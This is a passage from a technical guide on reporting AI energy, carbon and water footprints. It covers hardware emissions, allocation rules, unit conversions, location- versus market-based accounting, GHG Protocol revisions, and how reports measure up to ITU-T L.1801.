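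Morand and colleagues find that producing one card emitted around 50 kg in 2013 and around 200 kg for recent models. In *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026) modelled a GPU with twice the computing units and memory. Its embodied emissions rose by 89 per cent with vertically stacked parts and by 141 per cent with the less compact 2.5D packaging. Newer chips also do more work. Manufacturing emissions per chip rose 1.8-fold between TPU v5e and v6e, but Schneider and colleagues found that embodied emissions per calculation fell by about two thirds. Embodied emissions per request can therefore fall while a company's total rises.

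A company's annual emissions inventory will not show these lifetime shares. Google's inventory counts all the emissions from making a machine in the year it is bought, while a life cycle assessment spreads them over the machine's life. Schneider and colleagues give this as the main reason hardware made up about 32 per cent of Google's 2023 emissions but only about a quarter of the life cycle emissions of its AI machines.

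Disposal has the least evidence behind it. Schneider and colleagues include it, but the industry method used in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* does not. The boundary also matters for impacts other than carbon. Most of the metal depletion in Morand and colleagues' model comes from parts such as the circuit board and heat sink, which a boundary limited to electricity would exclude.

### Shared machines and cut-offs

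Most AI hardware serves many users, so a reporter needs an allocation rule to divide the shared impact among them. Léobet and colleagues divide Jean Zay's footprint by the GPU-hours used. Lucie used 574,564 of about 11.39 million in a year, so they assign it 5 per cent of the total. Dividing instead by the 12.75 million GPU-hours the machines could have supplied would have cut the result from 36.7 to 32.7 g per GPU-hour and left 11 per cent of the emissions unallocated.

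The measure used to allocate embodied emissions can change a model's reported footprint. Suppose a server with 1,000 g of embodied emissions to allocate each day runs model A for 18 hours, producing 20 million tokens, and model B for 6 hours, producing 60 million. Allocating by time gives A 750 g, while allocating by tokens gives it 250 g. Time is fairer here because each of A's tokens occupies the machine for longer. The Software Carbon Intensity formula also allocates embodied emissions by time, and by the share of the machine reserved.

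A cut-off rule lets the reporter drop items too small to matter. The safe procedure is to estimate an item before dropping it, as Léobet and colleagues did with the preparation of Lucie's training text, which came to less than 0.1 per cent. They left out the data centre building because it is more than fifty years old and they had no data, but neither reason shows whether its footprint is small.

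*Green500* omits the building and the cooling plant as minor. At Jean Zay, the cooling system and power equipment caused 41 per cent of manufacturing emissions, or 23 per cent of annualised manufacturing emissions after allowing for their long lives. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) puts emissions from the facility infrastructure of a 1 MW data centre at 2,400 tonnes over twenty years, or about 14 g per kilowatt-hour at full load. That adds 3 per cent to the emissions from electricity on a grid that emits 400 g per kilowatt-hour and more than 60 per cent on the French grid, so an item that is safe to omit in one country may not be in another. L.1801 has its own rules on cut-offs and allocation.

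### Double counting

Emissions from training a parent model are easily counted more than once. If ten firms fine-tune one open model and each reports the full 1,000 MWh used to train it, their reports add up to 10,000 MWh for the same training. Wang and colleagues avoided a version of this problem by filtering out re-uploads, format conversions and compressed copies, which involve no new training.

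Second-hand hardware raises the same problem. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running language models on discarded GPUs, reports results both with all of a card's embodied emissions assigned to its second life and with none assigned. If the first owner has already counted all of these emissions, the first method counts them twice. If the first owner spread them over ten years, as Léobet and colleagues do, and the card changes hands after six, the second method leaves 40 per cent uncounted.

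An estimate can also count overheads twice. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives its energy per token from Google's 0.24 Wh, which already includes cooling and power losses, and then multiplies by a PUE of 1.10. Its published factors give exactly 0.24 Wh for 500 tokens, three quarters of them in the prompt, so they still seem to include the overhead. The error is only about a tenth, but a reader could not find it without knowing the boundary of the original figure.

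Some overlap between accounts is intentional. A provider's emissions from electricity also belong in its customers' supply chain accounts, so that both have a reason to reduce them. Adding the two accounts together would count those emissions twice.

### A model boundary statement

The values below are invented. The statement gives the layers in the order used above:

> The 0.31 Wh per request consists of 0.18 Wh for accelerators, 0.06 Wh for the host, 0.03 Wh for idle reserve and 0.04 Wh for cooling and power losses (PUE 1.15). It covers the main model, the safety filter and the router, averaged over all data centres that serve the model. It excludes the network inside the data centre, estimated at under 1 per cent, and storage, the internet and users' devices, for which there is no estimate. Training is reported separately, at 1,000 MWh for the final run and 1,400 MWh for experiments, failed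 runs and fine-tuning. There is no parent model. Over a forecast 40 billion requests in two years, training adds 0.06 Wh per request. The provider will replace the forecast with the actual count when it retires the model. Hardware is also reported separately, at 0.008 g of CO2-equivalent per request for making the GPUs and servers, based on the manufacturers' figures and a six-year life. The provider allocates these emissions by GPU-hours used, so idle hours are shared among all requests. The hardware figure excludes buildings, cooling plant and disposal for lack of data.

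## Stating the units and converting energy to carbon and water

The last checklist item is the units of the results. A report on one model may need joules per token, watt-hours per request, megawatt-hours per training run and grams per kilowatt-hour, and confusing two of them can change a result by a factor of 1,000 or 3,600.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt (W) is one joule (J) per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws 1 W for an hour uses one watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 J.

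| Quantity | Equals |
|---|---|
| 1 Wh | 3,600 J |
| 1 kWh | 1,000 Wh, or 3.6 MJ |
| 1 GWh | 1,000 MWh, or 1 million kWh |
| 1 g/kWh | 1 mg/Wh |
| 1 litre/kWh | 1 mL/Wh |

The last two rows help with single requests. At 400 g/kWh, a request that uses 0.3 Wh causes 0.12 g (120 mg) of emissions. Someone who multiplies 0.3 by 400 without converting Wh to kWh gets 120 g, which is 1,000 times too high.

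Kim and colleagues make a typical slip in their own formula for inference:

energy per token (Wh) = power × inference duration ÷ (number of tokens × 3,600)

The per-token formula is correct if power is in watts and duration in seconds. A GPU that draws 500 W for 6 seconds uses 3,000 J. If it generates 300 tokens in that time, each token uses 10 J, or 0.0028 Wh. But the list of terms under the formula gives the unit of power as Wh. A reader who therefore enters the energy of the run (0.83 Wh) as the power gets 0.0000046 Wh per token, 600 times too low. The review's general formula, power × runtime × PUE, correctly lists power in watts, but it uses hours for time and includes the building's overhead, which the per-token formula leaves out.

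Ratios can go wrong too. Kim and colleagues give 1,141 J for one image and 3.4 MJ for a five-second video clip, and say the clip uses about 700 times as much energy as a high-quality image, but their figures give a ratio of nearly 3,000. The 700 presumably refers to a more energy-intensive image whose energy use they do not state.

Some charts show prompts per kilowatt-hour instead of energy per prompt, and averaging these rates gives the wrong mean energy per prompt. If one model answers 500 prompts per kWh and another 4,000, they use 2 Wh and 0.25 Wh per prompt, a mean of 1.125 Wh. Averaging the rates instead gives 2,250 prompts per kWh, or 0.44 Wh per prompt.

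A report should also distinguish CO2 from CO2-equivalent, which adds methane and other gases in proportion to their warming effect.

### Results to publish together

| Result | Unit | Detail to add |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per functional unit | Wh | The quantified service |
| Energy per token | J | Separate values for prompt, cached, generated and thinking tokens |
| Total energy over the period | MWh or GWh | Dates and number of requests |
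| CO2-equivalent | g per unit, tonnes in total | Operational emissions by both accounting methods; embodied emissions separately |
| Water | mL per unit, cubic metres in total | On-site use and power generation separately |
| Materials, where known | kg of antimony-equivalent | Source of the hardware data |

The total should be reported alongside the figure per request because one can rise while the other falls. Kim and colleagues warn of a rebound effect, in which a cheaper and more efficient service attracts more use. If energy per request falls by half and requests triple, total energy rises by 50 per cent.

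Antimony-equivalent is the usual unit for the depletion of metals and minerals. EcoLogits estimates this depletion for each request, along with primary energy, which is the energy in the fuel before a power station converts it. A gas plant with 50 per cent efficiency burns 2 MJ of gas to deliver 1 MJ of electricity, so a report should list primary energy and electricity in separate columns.

### Choosing a carbon intensity

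The 0.3 Wh request emits 0.03 g on a grid at 100 g/kWh, 0.12 g at 400 and 0.21 g at 700. Published training figures show the same effect. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* lists 552 tonnes for GPT-3's 1,287 MWh and 24.7 tonnes for BLOOM's 433 MWh, or 429 and 57 g/kWh. GPT-3's emissions were 22 times as high because it used about three times as much energy and its electricity emitted 7.5 times as much carbon per kWh.

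A provider with several data centres should weight each site's intensity by the energy used there. If 90 per cent of a service's energy comes from a grid at 100 g/kWh and 10 per cent from one at 700, the right average is 160 g/kWh. The simple average of the two sites is 400.

When the location is unknown, people use a world or regional average, often a tool's default. According to the table of tools by Kim and colleagues, Green Algorithms uses 475 g/kWh (the world average for 2018), Cumulator 447 (the EU in 2018), Eco2AI 436.5 and Experiment Impact Tracker 301. These defaults are multiplied by the default PUE, so for 10 kWh of computing, Green Algorithms' defaults give 7.9 kg of CO2-equivalent and Eco2AI's give 4.4 kg.

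Hourly emission factors matter most for work that can be delayed. Suppose a grid emits 200 g/kWh during eight sunny hours and 500 g/kWh during the other sixteen, an average of 400. A training run confined to the sunny hours emits half of what the yearly average would give. Kim and colleagues point out that inference has to happen when the user asks, so a provider cannot move it in the same way. For a service with a steady load, hourly and yearly factors give nearly the same total.

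The choice between average and marginal intensity depends on whether the aim is to assign each user a share of the grid's emissions or to estimate the effect of a change in demand. An average factor divides the grid's total emissions by its total electricity. A marginal factor is the intensity of the power stations that respond when demand changes. On a grid with 80 per cent hydro and nuclear power and 20 per cent gas at 450 g/kWh, the average is about 90 g/kWh. If a gas plant meets any extra demand, the marginal figure is 450 g/kWh, and the estimate for the 0.3 Wh request rises from 0.03 g to 0.14 g.

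The marginal factor better indicates whether a new data centre will raise emissions, but it is harder to establish because nobody can observe what the grid would have done without the new demand. In the short run, existing plants generate more electricity (the operating margin). If the demand lasts, companies build new plants (the build margin). GHG Protocol slides on its electricity rules included how to weight the two among the open questions. Footprints normally use the average factor, and a reporter who also gives a marginal result should keep it separate.

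Factors also differ in what they include. A figure for emissions at the power station omits the electricity lost on the lines, the extraction and transport of fuel, and the construction of the plant. If fuel supply adds 50 g to a factor of 400 and the lines lose 6 per cent, the factor at the data centre is 450 ÷ 0.94 = 479 g/kWh, and the request emits 0.14 g instead of 0.12 g. (L.1801 ranks the kinds of emission factor in an order of preference.)

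### Location-based and market-based accounting

Most companies that buy electricity follow GHG Protocol's rules for corporate emissions accounts, which call emissions from purchased electricity, heat, steam and cooling "Scope 2". According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the grids where an organisation operates, and the market-based method uses the emissions intensity of the electricity it has chosen to buy. Since 2015, the guidance has required the location-based method, and also the market-based method where contract information exists.

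Suppose two companies each use half the electricity on a grid that emits 400 g/kWh on average. Company A has contracts with the cleaner power stations, which average 100 g/kWh. The remaining stations, which average 700 g/kWh, supply company B on paper. Both companies use 0.3 Wh per request. By the location-based method, each reports 0.12 g per request. By the market-based method, A reports 0.03 g and B reports 0.21 g. The power stations emit the same amount under either method.

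Reported emissions match actual emissions only if B uses the 700 g/kWh emission factor of the residual mix, the electricity that nobody has claimed. If B uses the grid average instead, the companies report 0.15 g for every pair of requests while the power stations emit 0.24 g, so more than a third of the emissions goes unreported.

The choice between location-based and market-based accounting can make a large difference to an AI provider's reported emissions. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.023 g for the electricity used by a median Gemini prompt, which implies about 96 g/kWh, close to company A's position. Google's own study of its chips found that their lifetime electricity emissions were 2.7 times higher with the location-based method than with the market-based one. If the same ratio held for the prompt, its location-based figure would be about 0.06 g.

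People who favour the location-based method value its link to the physical grid. Two companies on one grid use the same factor. Neither can lower its result by buying certificates, but either can do so by moving work to a cleaner region or, with hourly factors, to a cleaner time of day. However, the method gives a company no credit for paying for a new wind farm, and it depends on good data. The Green Web Foundation, a group that works for a fossil-free internet, supports more detailed factors in its consultation response, *Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation Survey* (2026), because present location-based figures can "diverge significantly from the reality on the grid".

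Supporters of the market-based method argue that it records a decision the company controls, and that demand for clean electricity brings money to developers of clean power plants. Critics doubt the second claim, because yearly matching lets a company buy cheap certificates from plants that would have run anyway, or use certificates from sunny hours to cover its electricity use at night.

Yearly matching can hide emissions. For example, a data centre uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, and buys certificates for the same amount of solar power, generated at 300 MWh an hour over eight hours. Its electricity counts as carbon-free under yearly matching, but under hourly matching the certificates cover only 800 MWh, a third of its use. If the rest takes the residual mix of 700 g/kWh, the average is 467 g/kWh and the 0.3 Wh request emits 0.14 g, more than the location-based 0.12 g.

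An AI provider should publish both location-based and market-based carbon figures, along with the energy figure used to calculate them. A regulator could learn very little about the load on the local grid from the market-based figure alone, and could not tell from the location-based figure alone whether the provider has done anything about its electricity supply. The entry should also state the period over which energy certificates were matched to electricity use, the area they came from, and the emission factor applied to electricity they did not cover.

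### The revision of the GHG Protocol rules

The GHG Protocol has been revising its 2015 Scope 2 guidance since 2022, but the 2015 version still applies in late 2026. The proposals it put out for consultation from October 2025 to January 2026 would keep both the market-based and location-based methods. For market-based claims, large organisations would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and every claim would need a source that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. Electricity covered by neither a contract nor a residual mix would be assigned a fossil-fuel emission factor. For the location-based method, organisations would have to use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and credible.

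The GHG Protocol softened the hourly matching rule with exemptions for smaller organisations, standard load profiles for those without hourly data, a clause protecting existing contracts, and a phase-in over several years. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that, even so, only 22 per cent of respondents and 12 per cent of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, and that the data and audits would be a burden. The deliverability rule was more popular, with more support than opposition among non-profits, government bodies and academics.

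*Independent Standard Board* (2026), GHG Protocol's summary of its standards board's July 2026 meeting, describes two theories of how buying clean power cuts emissions. Under the "Three Pillars" theory, purchases cut emissions when they match consumption in time and place and pay for additional capacity. Under the "Market Expansion" theory, yearly matching and wide boundaries keep the market large and so bring in more money. In an informal poll, a supermajority supported developing two separate market-based metrics, each with its own permitted claims. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both.

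If this goes ahead, "market-based" will no longer identify a single method, which is another reason to state the matching rules now. GHG Protocol expects to release a draft of its consolidated corporate standard for consultation in the second quarter of 2027. It is writing the new rules with ISO, and they should take effect in 2028, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. A separate impact statement would cover the marginal question, meaning the emissions that a company's actions cause or avoid. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 public consultation on Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) collected views on how to calculate them.

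The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets criteria for corporate climate targets, has left hourly matching optional for now, but it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour with "granular" certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

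All of these rules concern a company's yearly accounts, whereas a figure per request is closer to a product footprint. GHG Protocol and ISO are writing a joint standard for product footprints but have not published a timetable.

### Water on site and at the power station

A data centre that cools by evaporation uses water directly. WUE (water usage effectiveness) is the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, so the reporter must multiply it by the energy before PUE is applied. If the 0.3 Wh request includes a PUE of 1.2, its computing energy is 0.25 Wh, which takes 0.25 mL of water at a WUE of 1 litre per kWh. Multiplying by the full 0.3 Wh would overstate the water use by 20 per cent.

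Power stations also use water, mostly for cooling, and this share should be calculated from the full 0.3 Wh. At the 0.86 litres per kWh that Léobet and colleagues use for French electricity, it adds 0.26 mL per request, which doubles the total. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* notes that published water figures usually omit this share, as well as the water used in making chips.

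Withdrawal is the water that a plant takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. A power station that takes 100 litres from a river and puts back 98 has withdrawn 100 and consumed 2. A withdrawal figure for one service and a consumption figure for another can therefore differ 50-fold even if the cooling is identical. Consumption is the better headline figure for a report on AI, but withdrawal still matters where a river runs low or where returned water is warm enough to harm fish.

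A litre of water also matters more in a dry region than in a wet one, so reports should give the location with the total, or at least the share used in areas short of water. A company with a contract for wind power from elsewhere may report zero carbon, but the power plants near its data centre still draw water from the same river. It therefore makes sense to calculate water use from the local grid even when the carbon figure is market-based.

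### The limits of PUE

ISO/IEC standards define both PUE and WUE. Because PUE is a ratio, it can get worse while energy use falls. For example, if servers draw 1,000 W, including 100 W for their own fans, and the building adds 200 W, the PUE is 1.20. Suppose the operator then switches to liquid cooling, which cuts the fans to 20 W and raises the building's share to 210 W. The total falls from 1,200 W to 1,130 W, but the PUE rises to 1.23 because the fans' power counts as computing power.

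A site can also lower its PUE by using more water, because evaporative cooling tends to need less electricity than mechanical chillers. This raises its WUE, so a report that gives only one of the two metrics may make the site look more efficient than it is. PUE also doesn't reflect how much useful work the servers do, so a hall full of idle machines could have an excellent PUE.

A data center's energy overhead changes with the season and the load, so a yearly average PUE may not fit a test that ran for one afternoon in August. A report should state which site or fleet the PUE describes, what period it covers, and whether it was metered or estimated from the building's design.

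### Rounding, ranges and dates

Rounding to the same number of decimal places affects small numbers more. A published 0.24 Wh could be anything from 0.235 to 0.245, about 2 per cent either way, while a published 0.03 g could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, about 17 per cent either way. Elsworth and colleagues' 0.03 g is the rounded sum of 0.023 and 0.010, which is 0.033 g. Over a billion prompts, the unrounded sum gives 33 tonnes and the rounded one 30. Two significant figures are usually enough, and reporters should round only the final result.

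If the energy is between 0.2 and 0.4 Wh and the carbon intensity is between 300 and 500 g/kWh, multiplying the two lows and the two highs gives emissions of 0.06 to 0.20 g. However, both inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, the relative uncertainties of 33 and 25 per cent combine to 42 per cent (the square root of the sum of their squares), which gives 0.07 to 0.17 g. The reporter should state which calculation produced the range.

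A carbon result has at least two dates, one for the energy measurement and one for the emission factor. A reader who sees only the publication date cannot tell if a 2018 grid average was applied to a 2026 measurement. The consultation evidence above also has more than one version. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) came out in July, and a corrected edition in August changed some respondent counts, so the percentages that Trellis reported may have shifted slightly.

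### Household comparisons

Elsworth and colleagues compare the energy used by the median Gemini prompt to less than nine seconds of television, which is correct for a set that draws about 100 W. The same energy would run a 50 W set for 17 seconds and a 200 W set for about 4. The comparison also has the weaknesses of the median.

Comparisons with homes have the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-3's estimated 1,287 MWh would supply about 120 households for a year at 10,500 kWh each, roughly the American average, or about 370 households at 3,500 kWh. Neither count includes the gas and petrol that the households burn. A water comparison may set a data centre's evaporation against a family's tap water, most of which returns to a river after treatment.

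Household comparisons can make AI's energy use seem very large or very small. Kim and colleagues cite a projection that AI in the United States will need as much electricity by 2028 as 22 per cent of American households, which sounds alarming, while nine seconds of television sounds negligible. Readers can check whether two such comparisons are compatible if they have the energy per request and the number of requests. A report that uses a household comparison should state the assumed wattage or yearly consumption next to it.

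## Checking the report against ITU-T L.1801

The checklist is only a proposal, so a reporter who fills in all seven items cannot claim conformance on that basis. L.1801 is a standard with requirements, and it covers much of the same material. ITU wrote it jointly with ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which numbers its version ES 204 135. The two versions have the same technical content and clause numbers, but ITU calls the annexes appendices. The annex letters below are ETSI's.

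Summaries of L.1801 tend to make it sound stricter than it is. The website *AI finally has an environmental report card* lists four life cycle stages that "every AI must account for", but clause 8.1.2.3 allows an assessment to cover only some of them. ETSI's drafting rules do not permit the word "must", so checking a report means seeing whether each clause uses "shall" or "should".

### From the 2022 templates to the approved text

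An ITU focus group had tried something similar in December 2022, when it approved *Reporting templates on artificial intelligence, augmented reality and machine learning* (2022), an informative document about dashboards for cities and companies. Its first table proposes seven indicators, including PUE, the share of training parameters reused from earlier models, and the carbon intensity of a company's electricity with and without green certificates. None of the seven measures the energy used by an answer or a training run. The meeting opened the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the templates define a token as a digital representation of value on a shared ledger, not as a unit of text processed by a language model.

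ITU registered the project that became L.1801 in July 2024. It grew out of a narrower item, ITU's *Guidelines for Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Greenhouse gas emissions*. At least two large AI providers contributed to the draft. Alibaba Group and Nokia's *Draft Recommendation ITU-T L.EnvAI* (2025) dealt with data collection, and the study group received Google's *Inputs and comments to Draft Recommendation ITU-T L.EnvAI* (2025) in October.

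Study Group 5, which handles ITU's environmental standards, consented to the text on 6 November 2025. This opened a last call for comments, and ITU approved the Recommendation on 6 February 2026. Kim and colleagues' literature review had a cut-off date six days before the consent, so they could describe the standards work only as under way.

ETSI put its final draft to a vote of its members from 8 April to 8 June 2026. The draft's introduction already describes the ETSI version as published, so anyone citing ES 204 135 should check the result in ETSI's catalogue and not cite the April draft as the standard. The ITU version is in force whatever the result of the vote.

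### How the AI life cycle fits into an LCA

L.1801 relies on L.1410 (ES 203 199 at ETSI), the two bodies' general LCA standard for information and communication technology (ICT), and adds material specific to AI. Many requirements in L.1801 refer to L.1410, so a reporter who wants to claim full compliance needs both documents. Clause 7 also allows a simplified LCA in some cases without naming a standard for it. The intended standard is presumably L.1411, which got the study group's consent at the same meeting, or its ETSI counterpart, *Guidance on simplified Life Cycle Assessments (LCA) of Information and Communication Technologies* (2026).

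An LCA has four stages. An AI system, in the terms that L.1801 borrows from ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338, has eight, from inception to retirement. Clause 8.1.1 maps one set onto the other:

| LCA stage | AI system | Equipment and site |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material acquisition | None | Materials for the hardware |
| Production | Inception, design and development, verification and validation; includes initial training | Manufacture of the hardware |
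| Use | Deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation; includes inference and continuous learning | Installation, maintenance, cooling, lighting |
| End-of-life treatment | Retirement, including deleting or archiving data | Treatment of discarded hardware |

L.1801 defines "embodied emissions" as the emissions from every LCA stage except use. Because initial training belongs to production, they include the electricity for that training as well as the making and scrapping of equipment, which is a wider meaning than in most of the literature on AI. The invented service in the model boundary statement had 0.008 g of hardware emissions and 0.06 Wh of training energy per request. On a grid that emits 400 g/kWh, the training adds 0.024 g, so the embodied emissions are 0.008 g in the usual sense and 0.032 g in L.1801's.

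L.1801 requires a separate figure for training, which removes most of this confusion. It also requires reporters to separate initial training from continuous learning, because a developer can measure initial training but has to estimate the learning that will happen while the system is in use.

Whether a round of training counts as initial or continuous depends on whether it creates a new system or updates an existing one. Under clause 6.2, updates, bug fixes and adaptation to new data belong to the same life cycle as long as the original requirements stay the same. If the requirements change, the result is a new AI system. A chatbot retrained monthly on recent news would therefore remain one system, and the retraining would fall under use. If the developer added image generation, the chatbot would probably become a new system with its own initial training. A commercial chatbot's original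 requirements are internal documents, so outsiders cannot check whether they have changed. The report should at least name the model versions it treats as one system.

The mapping also covers activities that many published figures omit. Storage and data transmission "shall" count in the stage where they occur, and the data should cover the connection from end to end. The user's device counts only if the reporter includes it within the boundary.

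### AI inside other products

Clause 8.1.2.1 distinguishes three situations. The system may consist entirely of AI, such as a language model. AI may be part of another ICT product, such as a video-conferencing service that writes summaries, or part of something outside the ICT sector, such as a car or a lift.

The standard's example is a refrigerator with a basic mode and an AI mode that adjusts the cooling to its contents. The functional unit is 200 litres of cooling space at 5 °C for ten years. If the unit specifies the basic mode, the assessor should leave the AI system out. If it specifies the AI mode, the assessor shall include it. If it specifies neither, the assessor should include AI according to typical use.

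Most reports on generative AI cover only the AI system. A company reporting on an assistant inside a search engine has to decide whether its figure covers the assistant or the whole search. To compare generative search with ordinary search, it also has to include the non-AI equipment, except for parts that are identical in both.

### Functional units and their weak points

Clause 8.1.2.2 requires a functional unit with a function and a quantity that measures it. In the clause's examples, the unit for text is the number of prompt, generated and thinking tokens. For images and video it is a number of bytes, and for speech recognition it is the size of the recording in bytes. The example for network management is a traffic forecast that an operator uses to decide when to switch equipment off and on, and it includes no quantity.

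The example for text is better than item 2 of the checklist because it names thinking tokens. Annex D, which tests the examples against the criteria for a good unit, leaves out thinking tokens. Nokia (2025) commented on the examples in October 2025, when they were still under discussion, so the annex may reflect an earlier draft. The annex is only informative, so a reporter should follow the clause. Neither the clause nor the annex mentions cached tokens.

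A figure per prompt may also serve as a functional unit if it includes full life-cycle impacts. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh would not qualify because it excludes training and hardware manufacturing.

Bytes are a poor unit for images. Suppose a model uses 1,000 J to generate a picture. That is 500 J per MB if the user saves it as a 2 MB PNG file, but 5,000 J per MB if the user saves it as a 200 kB JPEG file, although the model did the same work. File size also depends on the subject. A clear sky compresses much better than a crowd, while a diffusion model runs the same number of steps for both. Annex D nevertheless treats the number of bytes as accounting for image quality. By that measure, random noise would rate higher than the sky or the crowd because it hardly compresses.

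Speech recognition has the same problem. One minute of uncompressed speech takes 1.9 MB at 16,000 samples per second and 10.6 MB in CD-quality stereo. Annex D treats the recording's size as including recognition quality, but neither size depends on how many words the system got wrong.

These are examples, not requirements, and a note advises practitioners to choose a unit that suits the comparison they want to make. A report can therefore use width, height and sampling steps for an image, or seconds for audio, and still comply.

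For text, a note recommends that the functional unit include quality, in line with the system's requirements. Annex D does not specify whether quality means readable, grammatical, interesting or free of hallucination (invented facts). This matters most in comparisons, where clause 8.2.3 requires the same functional unit for both systems and a report of any differences in performance. If the unit consists only of token counts, a small model and a large one that each write 300 tokens count as delivering the same service, even if only the large model's answer is correct. Adding a success rate on a named test to the unit would account for that difference.

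L.1801 defines agents and notes that assessments "may become very complex" with them. It requires the assessor to state clearly when several AI systems together provide the function, which covers an agent that hands work to a second model. It gives no example of a functional unit for an agent. Tokens would be a poor unit, because an agent that fails twice before it succeeds would appear to deliver about three times as much service as one that succeeds at once. One finished task, including all calls and failed attempts, is a better unit and fits the general definition of a functional unit.

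### Cut-offs and allocation

A reporter may leave a process out only if it is insignificant by all of L.1410's criteria, which concern mass, energy, environmental significance and the cumulative effect of everything omitted. If the limit for all omissions together were 5 per cent of the total, six processes of 1 per cent each would fall below it individually but exceed it together. Modelled or secondary data are enough to justify an omission, so the reporter needs some estimate for the process but does not have to meter it.

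Google's exclusion of the internet would fail this test, as would Léobet and colleagues' exclusion of the data centre building, because neither is based on an estimate. The invented boundary statement also fails, because it excludes storage and the internet without an estimate.

For shared infrastructure, L.1801 requires the assessor to divide the full life cycle impact among users according to their usage, and suggests measuring usage by energy or time. Taken literally, this means users also share the impact of idle capacity. Google's inclusion of reserve machines is consistent with this, as is the choice by Léobet and colleagues to divide by the GPU-hours used rather than those available.

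The rule for foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, is vaguer. The assessor allocates the impacts of the model's hardware and pre-training according to "estimated inference volumes and number of derived models", if these figures exist. The two measures can give different results. Suppose pre-training used 1,000 MWh and four derived models now handle all the requests, with one handling 70 per cent. Dividing by the number of models assigns that model 250 MWh, while dividing by requests assigns it 700 MWh. L.1801 does not explain how to combine the two measures. Its notes advise caution because the volume of inference keeps growing, and acknowledge that further guidance would help.

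Guidance also differs on distillation. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* leaves the training of the teacher model out of the student's footprint. Under L.1801, the impacts of a model that serves as an input to another should be allocated by the downstream model's inference volume. A student model could therefore have a noticeably larger footprint under L.1801, so its report should state which rule the developer followed.

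### Measured energy, emission factors and impact categories

Primary data "shall" be measured energy use when this is available. A provider with meters in its data centre therefore cannot use the chips' rated power instead, but a customer with only API access to the model can use an estimate, as long as the report describes its source and assumptions.

Market-based emission factors are preferred, then location-based ones, with a global average used only when nothing else is reasonably available. The market-based factor "should" be used when it is known, "for the most accurate results".

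The preference can determine which of two models has the lower reported emissions. In the earlier example of two companies on one grid, company A had a market-based factor of 100 g/kWh and company B 700 g/kWh. If A's model uses 0.6 Wh per request and B's uses 0.3 Wh, A reports 0.06 g and B reports 0.21 g, even though A's model uses twice the energy. With the location-based factor of 400 g/kWh, the figures are 0.24 g for A and 0.12 g for B. L.1801 does not prevent a reporter from publishing both sets of figures, and it has no rule on whether certificates must match consumption by the hour or by the year. Factors should also include line losses and other emissions upstream of the data centre as far as possible.

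Climate change is the only impact category that L.1801 requires. It recommends a broad approach and discusses water, minerals and metals, fossil resources and biodiversity, but leaves the choice to the assessor. A report can therefore comply fully if it covers only carbon, but not if it gives only watt-hours, even if it answers all seven items of the checklist.

### The reporting clause and the compliance statement

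Clause 8.1.6 lists the contents of the report:

- a description of the AI system, with its components, functions and operational context
- the functional unit
- the system boundary, with the life cycle stages and components it includes
- the sources and quality of the data, the emission factors and their sources, and a justification of any assumptions, allocations and cut-offs
- energy consumption, with training and inference separate
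- a breakdown by LCA stage, which is only a recommendation

The clause presents these points as guidelines and phrases most of them as instructions. It uses "shall" only once, for a statement of full or partial compliance. The sensible reading of its clumsy phrase "exceptions to partial compliance" is that a partial claim lists every departure and gives the reason for it.

It is less clear when a claim has to be partial. Clause 8.1.2.3 allows a boundary that covers only part of the life cycle, while clause 8.1.3.2 requires data collection to cover all stages. A report on inference alone satisfies the clause on boundaries but not the one on data, so the safe course is to claim partial compliance. For the invented service, the statement might read:

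> This report partially complies with Recommendation ITU-T L.1801 (02/2026). It excludes the internet and storage because the provider has no estimate for them, and buildings, cooling plant and hardware disposal because data are lacking. It includes no sensitivity analysis because the provider has not yet tested other forecasts of the number of requests.

L.1801 does not name a body that checks such statements, but they are still useful to a buyer because each exception identifies something missing from the total.

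### The seven items against the clauses

| Checklist item | Where in L.1801 | What the text provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and modality | 8.1.2.1, 8.1.2.2, 8.1.6 | Function, type of integration, system description | Function required |
| 2. Token counts | 8.1.2.2, Annexes C and D | Prompt, generated and thinking tokens | Example only |
| 3. Hardware | 8.1.3.2, Annex C | Server types, GPU models, memory | Part of the data to collect |
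| 4. Operating conditions | 8.1.3.2, Annex C | PUE in the clause; utilisation, throughput, latency and requests per hour in the annex | Mostly informative |
| 5. Measurement tools | 8.1.3.2, 8.1.6, Annex C | Measured energy, data sources and quality | Measurement required when available |
| 6. System boundary | 8.1.2.3, 8.1.2.4, 8.1.6 | Stages, components, cut-off rules | Required |
| 7. Units | 8.1.2.2, 8.1.3.2, Annex C | A quantifiable functional unit; kWh for energy | Functional unit required |

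Item 4 is the weakest match. L.1801 does not mention batch size, precision or serving software, although Delavande and colleagues found a twelvefold difference between requests served singly and in batches. Two providers could run the same model on the same GPU, comply fully with L.1801 and publish figures that differ by that much, and neither report would explain why. These details would fit best under "operational context" in the system description.

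Item 5 has a similar gap. It requires reporters to give their data sources and assess data quality, but does not mention tool versions, sampling intervals or the subtraction of idle power. A reporter could describe the source as "GPU power readings" and leave out that the sensor recorded only a quarter of the running time.

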